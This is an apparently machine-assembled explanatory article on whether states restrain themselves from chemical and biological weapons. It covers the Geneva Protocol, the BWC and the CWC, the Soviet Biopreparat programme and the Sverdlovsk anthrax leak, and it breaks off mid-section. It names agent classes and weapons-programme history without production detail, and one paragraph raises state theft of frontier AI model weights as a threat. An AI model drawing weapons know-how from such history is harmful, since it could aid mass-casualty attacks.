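# State chemical and biological weapons use as evidence on state restraint

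## What does it mean to say that states restrain themselves from mass-casualty weapons?

Chemical weapons kill or injure by poison, biological weapons by disease. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and governments have since agreed on three treaties against one or both kinds of weapon: the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. Some states built arsenals despite the treaties, and a few used the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held enormous chemical stocks through the Cold War but never used them against each other.

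The restraint claim is the common belief that deterrence and institutions keep states from misusing the capabilities they hold for mass-casualty attacks. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect punishment or failure. A mass-casualty attack is one that kills, or aims to kill, hundreds of people or more. Poisoning a single defector does not count, nor does using gas to drive soldiers out of a trench.

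The strongest version of the claim is that states have practical reasons for restraint, whether or not their governments are decent. A state has a capital, an army, an economy and known leaders, so its victims and their allies know where to strike back. It has signed treaties, and the other signatories can isolate it. Its weapons programme depends on ministers, officers and scientists, any of whom may stall or leak. It also has tanks and aircraft, so it seldom needs chemical or biological weapons to win. A terrorist group has almost nothing comparable to lose or to fall back on. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995, had no cities that an enemy could threaten. Recent history also gives the claim some support. In *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* (2019), analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think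 tank, judged that the prospect of large-scale chemical war between states had continued to fade.

Whether states restrain themselves affects where a good deal of money and attention should go. If they do, defenders can concentrate on keeping materials and know-how away from terrorists. If they don't, a dangerous capability is worse in the hands of a capable state than in those of terrorists, because the state has laboratories, trained staff, a military budget and no police force above it. The Islamic State group gives some idea of how much those assets matter. CSIS noted that it used captured territory, facilities and personnel to make better chemical weapons than such groups usually can.

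The same reasoning now applies to artificial intelligence. A state might steal the weights of a frontier model (the learned numbers that make up one of the most capable AI systems) and run the model without its developer. Anyone who fears this less than a terrorist having the same model is relying on the claim that states restrain themselves.

### The weapons and the three treaties

*What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a chemical weapon as a chemical used to cause intentional death or harm through its toxic properties. The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Choking agents such as chlorine injure the lungs. Blister agents such as sulfur mustard burn the skin, eyes and airways, and wound far more people than they kill. Nerve agents such as sarin, VX and the Novichok group disrupt the nervous system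 and can kill quickly in tiny amounts. The legal test is purpose, so chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical unless someone intends to hurt people with it. Police may lawfully use tear gas, but it is a chemical weapon when an army uses it as a method of warfare.

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin, and they fall under both conventions. Symptoms of infection usually take days to appear, so a government may not know at first whether it has suffered an attack or a natural outbreak, which makes retaliation harder. Some diseases also pass from person to person, and an attacker cannot be sure that they will stay within the target area. That risk gives the attacker a reason for caution apart from the threat of retaliation.

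The Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but lets states make and store them. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads it as a contract, because its parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". A state attacked with gas could lawfully reply with gas, and the Protocol did not protect colonies, insurgent groups or countries that had not joined. Many governments stated these limits in formal reservations when they joined. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, observes that the reservations largely turned the Protocol into a promise not to use the weapons first. Most have since been withdrawn, and most lawyers now hold that the ban on use binds every state, including those that never joined. The Protocol provided for no inspectors or penalties, and for decades the main sanction for breaking it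 was the retaliation it allowed. Since 1987 the UN Secretary-General has had a mechanism for investigating alleged attacks.

The BWC, in force since 1975, goes much further on paper. Its members promise never, under any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. One member's breach does not release the others. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a reference page of the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 member states. The treaty has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request. Governments are still arguing over how to check compliance. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from the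 Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, the working group that handles verification ended its August 2026 session with five negotiating days left to finish its report for a 2027 review conference.

The CWC, in force since 1997, has the verification system that the BWC lacks. The treaty text, in NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*, bans making, holding, transferring and using chemical weapons, and separately bans "any military preparations" to use them. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare what it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, and the state must destroy its stocks on a fixed schedule. *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the treaty had 193 members in December 2025 and that the OPCW had overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023.

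Destroying a state's declared chemical weapons does not account for any it has hidden. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from Syria's undeclared arsenal, thirteen years after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty allows one member to demand a challenge inspection of hidden sites in another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it, but no member demanded one in the treaty's first two decades.

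Several bodies handle punishment under the CWC. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat, its permanent staff, establishes the facts. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, assesses them and can tell a member to correct a violation by a deadline. The Conference, where all members sit, makes the final decision. Article XII of the treaty allows it to suspend an offender's treaty rights, recommend collective measures to the other members, and refer grave cases to the UN. Only the UN Security Council can order force, and CSIS pointed out that Russia has repeatedly used its veto there to block accountability for chemical attacks.

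Trapp, who advised on the treaty's negotiation and then spent 13 years on the OPCW's staff, adds that the text is vague about who makes the final decision that a state has broken it, and that the negotiators considered that decision political. For its first two decades, the OPCW also had no standing team to identify attackers. It gained one after more than 80 states voted to give it that task. War on the Rocks' *The Blame Game* described the vote as a sign of growing resistance to Russian obstruction. In 2020, the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Secretariat had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. The OPCW also depends on its members for money, and Koblentz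 (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### Why a state might hold back

Treaties are only one possible reason for restraint. CSIS's *Restoring Restraint* (2018) named four sources: deterrence (fear of retaliation), norms (law and institutions), taboos (moral revulsion) and a lack of benefit (low military value). All four can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions, which is why the historical cases are worth studying.

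If states hold back because they fear retaliation, their restraint should depend on who the victim is. A state will spare enemies who can hit back, or whose allies can, but may well gas people who have neither weapons nor allies. It will also favour attacks that it can deny, since nobody can punish an unknown attacker. CSIS thought that deterrence had historically been a weak part of the system for controlling chemical weapons, and not only because governments were timid. Threats of punishment are better suited to preventing a single spectacular attack, while recent users have tended to attack repeatedly. Any punishment responds to the latest attack, and the attacker keeps what it gained from the earlier ones.

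If law and institutions restrain states, joining a treaty should change how they behave. States should disarm after joining, and breaches should be most common among non-members and where verification is weakest. There should therefore be more cheating on the BWC than on the CWC, because the BWC has weaker verification. Compliance does not require idealism, since on the CSIS account states obey because they value their standing, want the rules to bind others, or fear enforcement. Syria does not fit this explanation well, because its government, as Koblentz recounts, kept using chemical weapons after it joined the CWC in 2013 and after inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile.

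Moral taboo makes the most demanding prediction of the four, which is that a government will hold back even when gas would work, the victim is helpless and no one would find out. CSIS was sceptical that many governments are like this. It described the taboo on chemical weapons as temporary and regional, since whatever horror Europe felt after the First World War did not prevent the gas chambers of the Holocaust or reach the Middle East of the late 1980s. Denials are ambiguous evidence of a taboo, because a government that lies about a gas attack may know that the world finds such attacks shameful, or may simply want to avoid the consequences.

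A final explanation is that these weapons have little military value, which predicts that states will use them where they are useful. Masks and suits make gas less effective against a trained army, and a state with nuclear weapons has little need of it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) argues that the CWC came about when the major powers no longer had much use for the weapons it banned. On this view, the risk of use is greatest where victims have no protection and where terror is the aim. Writers disagree about how useful gas is even in those cases. The same institute judges Syria's attacks largely ineffective in achieving military objectives, whereas CSIS's *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East* holds that they highlighted the weapons' military effectiveness. The second reading is more worrying, because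 restraint based on a low opinion of a weapon lasts only until someone shows that the weapon works. It also fits an earlier CSIS warning that analysts had counted deaths but overlooked the value of gas for intimidation and for putting down revolts.

When two well-armed states face each other and neither uses its gas, their restraint is weak evidence for any one of the four accounts, since all four predict it. A better test is a state that has signed the treaties and whose potential victims obstruct its aims, have no protection against gas, and have no allies to retaliate for them. Fear of retaliation and low military value then give the state no reason to hold back, so only law and taboo do. Scholars have tried to separate the accounts statistically, but much of the argument still depends on individual cases like this.

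### Five acts that people run together

To say that a state "has chemical weapons" and to say that it "would use them" are different statements, and the second covers several acts that differ in risk and in purpose. It helps to keep five apart:

1. Secret possession. A state makes or keeps the weapons and hides them.
2. Preparation for use. It fills munitions, trains troops to fire them and writes plans for doing so.
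3. Use on people who cannot answer in kind, such as rebels, a minority at home or a weaker neighbour.
4. Use on an enemy who can answer in kind, or with something worse.
5. Mass-casualty use across borders, meaning an attack meant to kill hundreds of people or more in another country.

The entries can overlap. A state may commit a massacre across a border against a weak neighbour or a strong one, and using gas to harass troops counts as use but not as mass-casualty use. An assassination with a nerve agent also targets someone who cannot retaliate in kind, often on foreign soil, but it is much smaller in scale than a massacre. The law has also distinguished between these acts. The Geneva Protocol permitted possession and preparation, while the CWC forbids possession, preparation and use in separate clauses.

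Evidence about one act, such as stockpiling, is weak evidence about another, such as use, because each faces different obstacles. A secret stockpile is illegal, but while it stays secret it provokes no retaliation and harms nobody, so it cannot show whether fear or conscience would have stopped its owner from using it. Some states build arsenals they hope never to use. Syria's programme dates from the 1970s, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute describes its purpose as deterring war with Israel. Syria never used the weapons against Israel, but the Assad government later used them on its own population in the civil war. An observer in 2010 could not have predicted this from the preceding decades of non-use.

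Preparation is somewhat stronger evidence of intent than possession, though armies also prepare for things they hope to avoid, and under the Geneva Protocol they could lawfully prepare to retaliate. Use on the defenceless is strong evidence about a government's scruples, because it shows that neither law nor revulsion was enough to stop that government on that occasion. It is much weaker evidence about whether fear would restrain the same leaders, because they had little to fear, so it cannot settle whether they would attack a nuclear power. The reverse inference is stronger, since a government willing to gas an army that can reply in kind is unlikely to hesitate to gas villagers who cannot.

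Restraint in one setting is an equally poor guide to restraint in another. Russia had destroyed nearly 40,000 metric tons of declared chemical weapons by 2017. In 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, and the British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A state could destroy an arsenal built for a great war and still keep the much smaller quantity needed for an assassination.

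## Why did the Soviet Union expand its germ weapons programme after signing the ban?

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972, and then violated it for about twenty years with the largest germ weapons programme any country has run. The claim that states show restraint has to account for this violation. It also has to account for the fact that there is no proof Moscow ever used these weapons to kill on a large scale, and that very little of what it built seems to have reached other states or terrorists.

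### From the American renunciation to Biopreparat

The programme was much older than the treaty. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that when the programme began in 1928, no other country had one, and neither Germany nor the United States was then an enemy. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, and Raymond Zilinskas published a 900-page history of the programme in 2012. Russia keeps the archives closed, so they relied heavily on interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists.

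By the late 1960s the Soviet germ weapons programme had lost favour. The country had a growing nuclear arsenal, and some Defence Ministry officials complained that the germ weapons effort solved no problems. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme. According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a CIA assessment from that year informed the decision. The agency believed that the Soviet military was sceptical of germ weapons and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other work.

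Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Moscow opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final wording and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection.

According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the very end of 1971, before the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 10 April 1972. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates the decision less precisely, to between 1969 and 1971, which is also before the signing. Soviet leaders had already decided to expand the programme when they signed, so they did not sign in good faith. Once the treaty came into force in March 1975, the whole programme violated it.

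Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly reported to the 15th Directorate, the military department in charge of germ weapons. Zilinskas says a top-secret 1971 edict ordered its creation, while Smithson attributes it to a joint 1973 decree of party and government. Many Biopreparat sites did make medicines and veterinary products for sale at home and abroad, and a separate 1974 edict promoted biotechnology across Soviet medicine, farming and industry, so a new microbiology institute needed little explanation.

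Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Smithson gives the same range, although her figures for the separate ministries add up to more than seventy, presumably because many institutes did weapons work alongside ordinary science. She estimates a total staff of about 65,000, with about 30,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate, and 10,000 working on weapons against crops and livestock. These staff figures rely heavily on a 1999 book co-written by Ken Alibek, a military doctor who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, and Leitenberg's paper gives no staff total to check them against. Even if the true figures were half as large, the programme was far larger than Iraq's later one, which employed about 500 people by Smithson's estimate.

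At least seven or eight of the Soviet sites were reserve plants, ready to start production if a major war with the United States seemed near. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of the order. Alibek also described a large routine output in peacetime. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that he exaggerated, yet Western visitors were later astonished by the plants' capacity. A reserve plant can be huge and mostly idle, however, so that capacity does not show that Alibek was right about output.

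### Did Moscow think that Washington was cheating?

All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed remembered compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that many Soviet soldiers and planners really did distrust the United States. Nothing on military technology appeared in print in the Soviet Union without official approval, and they assumed the same was true of American publications. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a speculative article on future germ weapons, which would have looked to a Soviet officer like a statement of policy.

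Senior officials had less reason to believe that the Americans were cheating. Zilinskas judges that senior intelligence officers must have known from raw reports that the American programme had closed. Leitenberg adds that in two decades Soviet intelligence never found where the supposed American work was going on. Military intelligence also often exaggerated American capabilities to win money for favoured projects. The officials who spread the claim of American cheating may therefore have done so because it was useful, even if laboratory staff sincerely believed it.

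American agencies may have fed the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army tried to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they kept sending messages through a double agent, who claimed that a covert offensive programme continued. The CIA and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, learned of this only in early 1971. The messages stopped by the middle of that year, some months before the Central Committee's decision.

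The 2012 history, as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, called the deception operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. Two years later Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists, and had seen Central Committee documents that never mention the deception. The documents are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, while the decision dates from 1971. The interviews are better evidence, although very few people knew about the decision when the leadership made it. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, since the deception could have reinforced Soviet beliefs without changing the decision.

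### Scientists who needed money and a general who needed a purpose

Soviet biologists had a more practical reason to want the programme. Stalin and then Khrushchev had protected Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and kept it out of Soviet teaching and farming until 1964. By 1970 the country lagged far behind the West in molecular biology. Zilinskas attributes what followed mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically skilled biochemist who became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum on the need to apply the new biotechnology to weapons. He modelled it on a physicist's 1938 letter to Stalin in favour of a nuclear bomb.

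In a remark that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov told colleagues that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov was not personally interested in weapons research, and that he wanted political influence and funds to hand out to scientists he favoured.

He also needed military support, and got it from General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military side of the programme since the 1950s. Smirnov was defending his weapons against colleagues who thought them useless in the nuclear age. The American withdrawal may have strengthened their case, since Washington had decided that such weapons lacked military value. Genetic engineering let Smirnov promise something new. Zilinskas believes that the General Staff, the military's planning body, actually made the decision,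 because the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the Defence Ministry. Brezhnev may still have welcomed the plan. He was pursuing better relations with Washington, and a large secret arms programme would have reassured critics at home that he had not become weak on defence.

Some of this rests on thin evidence. The account of the memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the programme's first defector, who never read it and heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. Nearly all the interviewees regarded Ovchinnikov as the decisive figure, but they were scientists whom the General Staff kept out of its discussions, so they would naturally see the scientists' lobbying more clearly than the generals' reasoning. Even so, the timing is hard to explain without Ovchinnikov. The ministry running the programme considered it stagnant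 and the United States had just given up its own, yet within about two years the Soviet leadership chose to rebuild the programme on a vast scale.

Ministers, officers and scientists might have restrained the programme, but leading members of all three groups pressed for it or allowed it. Those who later came to dislike the work had no way to voice their objections. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred former Soviet weapons scientists, describes recruits who took seemingly ordinary research jobs and learned the purpose in stages, signing a new secrecy pledge at each. One vomited within minutes of learning the truth. Many had moral objections but believed they could not quit without extreme consequences, and no senior scientist escaped and told the West about the programme until 1989.

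### Secrecy and a treaty without inspectors

Zilinskas reports that the programme had a higher secrecy classification than nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons were legal and biological weapons were about to become illegal. Even the party's defence industry department and the government's Military-Industrial Commission, which normally evaluated new weapons, had little say at the start. The ban thus gave the programme's backers a reason to exclude the people best placed to question it.

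By hiding the programme, Moscow gave up any deterrent value it might have had, so open deterrence was not a reason for expanding it. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, had publicly declared the Red Army "fully prepared" to answer gas and germ attacks in kind, and the leadership thought that a gross indiscretion even then. After 1972 no Soviet official could repeat the threat without admitting a treaty violation. Zilinskas thinks that surprise was one of the programme's attractions.

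The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had no inspections, which made expanding the programme look safe. Zilinskas lists the good odds of concealment among six factors behind the decision, and Moscow could also veto any Security Council investigation. Inspectors might have struggled anyway, because laboratories and fermenters that make vaccines can also be used to make weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors did compel Iraq to admit to a germ weapons programme that it had hidden among civilian sites, but Iraq had been defeated and the inspectors had far more power than any BWC inspector would have had. The lack of inspections explains why cheating seemed low-risk, but not why the Soviet Union wanted to cheat, since the United States signed the same treaty and gave up its germ weapons.

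### What were the weapons for?

Leitenberg and Zilinskas admitted in their history that they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons, whom it meant to attack or in what circumstances. None of the scientists they interviewed was cleared to see war plans. The scientists offered educated guesses based on conversations with military colleagues, and Zilinskas later combined these with what historians know of the General Staff's thinking.

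In Zilinskas's reconstruction, germ weapons were meant mainly for an all-out nuclear war, where they would have struck the survivors and, if the war dragged on, their crops and livestock. In a war with limited use of nuclear weapons, the targets would have been airfields, ports and depots behind the front. Many of the scientists named China, whose vast population worried Soviet generals during the 1969 border fighting. Zilinskas thinks Moscow would probably not have used germ weapons in a purely conventional or local war, except perhaps to rescue a losing campaign against China or NATO. Alibek, however, said that Russia kept an offensive programme because it considered the weapons effective in mountainous country and in some low-intensity conflicts.

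Alibek also gave the most definite account of plans for total war. Smithson repeats, largely as fact, his account that Soviet doctrine marked out American and NATO targets for germ weapons, and that in 1988 the leadership assigned some of them to the SS-18, an intercontinental missile with multiple warheads. Leitenberg and Zilinskas looked for supporting evidence and found none. They write that no such missile system "was ever completed" or tested. The delivery systems they could confirm were for medium bombers and other aircraft, which could reach Alaska but no other part of the United States. Leitenberg infers that the real targets were Europe, NATO forces in and around it, and China.

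Officials may have ordered a missile in 1988 that engineers never finished, in which case Alibek was describing a plan and his critics were describing the existing arsenal. Smithson and Zilinskas disagree about how much he could have known. Smithson says that top staff such as Alibek had access to information about the entire programme, whereas Zilinskas says that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for high-level decisions. The evidence on delivery also weakens one of Zilinskas's own scenarios, in which the Soviet Union spreads disease among American survivors of a nuclear war, because this would have required some way to reach them.

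Pasechnik suggested that the doctrine may have included covert attacks on cities, which Moscow could deny. If he was right, Soviet planners had thought about how to avoid retaliation, as the deterrence account predicts. But this is one witness's impression, and no one has published a plan for such attacks.

### Exposure without an end

Pasechnik directed one of the programme's main research institutes. He defected to Britain in 1989, in late October according to Leitenberg or in March according to Zilinskas. British and American officials questioned him at length, and in mid-March 1990 the two governments presented a joint diplomatic protest in Moscow asking the Soviet Union to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, their foreign ministers and other senior officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times with the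 Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or his foreign minister, without success.

Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the Soviet Union had a germ weapons programme, but Politburo papers show, in Leitenberg's judgement "with absolute certainty", that he knew it did. The Politburo had been discussing the programme since November 1986 under the name "Special Problems". Smithson, relying on Alibek and others, writes that Gorbachev approved a five-year plan for new weapons in the winter of 1987, at a cost of about a billion dollars. The proposals before the Politburo called for destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else. This was a limited concession because the reserve plants could have replaced the stocks.

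Leitenberg's evidence supports both the view that Gorbachev lied by choice and the view that he lied because he had lost control. Military officials habitually lied to the Politburo. In those same months Gorbachev was dealing with German reunification, food shortages, independence movements and hard-liners whose support he needed, some of whom tried to overthrow him in August 1991. A fight with the generals over germ weapons would have done him considerable political harm. The protests stayed in diplomatic channels, so his denials barely damaged his public standing. It is impossible to say whether open accusation would have changed his behaviour.

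Early in 1992, under American pressure, Russia's president Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until that March. He promised Washington and London that he would abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. Leitenberg says that Yeltsin assumed a decree would be enough and then lost interest. Zilinskas says instead that Yeltsin tried to close the programme but the Defence Ministry undermined him.

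In September 1992, after more defectors had come forward, the United States and Britain declared that the work was still going on. That month Russia agreed in the Trilateral Statement to let both governments into its military biological sites. This was the closest the BWC had come to having an inspection system. Russian negotiators dragged out the talks on how to implement the agreement from 1993 until the talks ended in 1996. American and European aid paid to convert the civilian sites run by Biopreparat and the Agriculture Ministry, and foreigners who gained entry could confirm that the work there had become legitimate, but the three main Defence Ministry laboratories stayed closed to foreigners.

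"Failure of civilian control" fairly describes 1990 to 1992, when two successive leaders could not or would not make the military obey commitments given to foreign governments. It fits 1971 less well, because the party leadership approved the expansion, even if it left the details to soldiers. Civilian control would therefore not have prevented it. A government may break a promise about such weapons because its leaders are lying or because they cannot enforce it, and for long periods foreign governments could not tell which was true in Moscow.

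### Does the programme still exist?

After Vladimir Putin took power at the end of 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again claimed that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research. In 2012 Putin published an essay that listed "genetic" weapons among those of the more distant future, and his defence minister promised to carry out the tasks it set. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found this alarming because a genetic weapon would almost certainly breach the BWC, but the essay's mention of such weapons does not show that Russia had a working programme.

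In its April compliance report, the US State Department (2025) states that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" in violation of the treaty. It judges that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and that the resulting programme can produce and deploy weapons for a range of military purposes. The public evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The report cites costly renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once worked on germ weapons, incomplete annual declarations, and a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. Its definition of a "program" can also cover research or planning without any stockpile. The two governments held no talks on the matter in 2024, although Washington imposed sanctions that year on Russian bodies it linked to chemical and biological weapons.

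Little of this is new, as Arms Control Today (2005) reported a US finding in almost the same words twenty years earlier. The US government may have secret evidence that justifies its confidence, but outsiders cannot check it. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that there was no way of knowing whether the closed laboratories still did offensive work, or how much. He and Zilinskas also allowed in their history that the situation might be better than people feared.

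Russia rejects the charge. After an earlier American report, its Foreign Ministry said that Russia was dedicated to strict adherence to the treaty, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. In June 2020, the ministry's spokeswoman said that the latest American findings could hardly count as serious analysis and that Washington was hiding its own breaches, according to TASS's *State Department’s report on arms control covers US’s own violations, says diplomat*. At the United Nations in October 2025, Vorontsov (2025) praised the BWC as a pillar of international security in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. In the same debate, the United States recalled the 1969 renunciation and promised to strengthen the treaty.

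Moscow has made similar accusations against the United States. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports a Russian Defence Ministry claim that papers released by the US intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, prove that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine did military work. The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied dangerous diseases. Studying a disease is lawful under the BWC if the purpose is protective or otherwise peaceful, so such a map cannot show a violation. *Kyiv comments on US intelligence chief's claims about "US biolabs" in Ukraine* (Kutielieva and Tyshchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Foreign Ministry called Gabbard's own claims groundless.

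The American response to a death in Siberia shows how little trust remains. In October 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026) described conflicting official accounts of how a plague institute employee had died. Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the United States warned Moscow that its silence ran counter to its international health obligations. Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026) describes a formal request for more information. Nothing in these reports points to weapons work, and institutes study plague to control it. But Russia's silence gets less benefit of the doubt because the Soviet Health Ministry once asked its anti-plague institutes to look for possible weapons.

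### Why was there no known use, and so little spread?

The deaths that investigators have traced to the programme came from accidents, above all the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. A state that prepares on this scale to attack cities and food supplies has not ruled out such attacks on moral grounds, so the absence of a deliberate massacre is not evidence of moral restraint. Nearly all the plans that witnesses describe were for a war with the United States, NATO or China that never came. These enemies also had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation may well have helped to prevent that war. The germ weapons add little to the case for deterrence, because the same fear was already keeping the Soviet Union from using its other weapons against these enemies.

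Western ignorance was also dangerous. The CIA had been badly wrong in 1969 about the Soviet military's interest in germ weapons. If war had begun before Pasechnik defected, Western governments would have been trying to deter germ attacks with little idea of how thoroughly Moscow had prepared for them.

The lack of spread to others is more surprising. In 1991 the Soviet economy collapsed, funding cuts reached even the weapons laboratories, and thousands of people with rare and dangerous skills faced an uncertain future. Leitenberg nevertheless concludes that "virtually no proliferation apparently took place". The foreign conversion money may have helped by giving some of these scientists legitimate work, though he does not claim to have shown that it did. The word "apparently" is important because knowledge that leaves with people is hard to trace, and no outsider can audit the military laboratories.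 The Soviet state also had its own reason to share nothing, since any customer would have learned that it was breaking the treaty.

The transfers of knowledge that historians can document went to the Soviet Union. Soviet researchers learned from Japan's wartime germ weapons unit and from books by a leading scientist in the American wartime programme. The design of one Soviet munition closely resembled an American one whose details the US government had declassified. When the US government moved to reclassify many of its old documents in 2001, some of the reports had been circulating for more than 35 years.

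## What did the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak show about detection and blame?

The deadliest known accident in the Soviet germ weapons programme happened in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the south of the city, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. A Russian president first publicly held the military responsible 13 years later, and scientists published proof of the spores' source two years after that.

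### The official story

Anthrax mainly infects livestock. People can catch it by handling sick animals, eating contaminated meat or breathing in spores, but doctors do not consider it contagious between people. It was common enough among animals in the Sverdlovsk region that an outbreak there did not look suspicious in itself.

The authorities' public measures in 1979 were consistent with an outbreak caused by contaminated meat. Posters warned against uninspected meat, police shot stray dogs, and officials at roadblocks burned meat coming into the city from the south. Clinics also vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible in the worst-hit district. Local medical officials later told Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). *Soviet anthrax leak revisited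 as source of covid-19 sought*, in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, quotes Romanenko, a local health official who spent months with colleagues seizing and testing meat. He said they all understood that the meat story was "utter nonsense".

Moscow gave foreigners its first official answer on 20 March 1980. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), it said there had been an ordinary outbreak among animals, and people had fallen ill from meat sold without veterinary checks. In August 1986, four Soviet physicians gave a much more detailed account to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported the ban on germ weapons. They blamed a 29-ton batch of badly sterilised bone meal, which a plant near the city had sold as animal feed in late March 1979 (Meselson, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*,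 1986). They said private owners then slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat. The physicians counted 96 patients and 64 deaths, and attributed every death to intestinal anthrax.

### How the map ruled out meat

Meselson finally took a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The team did not have the hospital files, so it reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 dead, with their addresses, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families, to find out where the patients had been before they fell ill. The team also checked gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. It dropped three people whose tissue did not support the diagnosis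 and added one unidentified man. The final table had 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

The researchers knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, including some survivors. They mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived in it, bringing the total to 60 of 66. Counting those three by their homes was a little generous, but 57 of 66 would have been nearly as striking. Of the remaining six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them into the strip.

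The anthrax cases of five army reservists helped to date the leak. The men lived and worked outside the affected part of the city, but had attended classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. If they caught anthrax at the base, they did so during the day, no earlier than that Monday.

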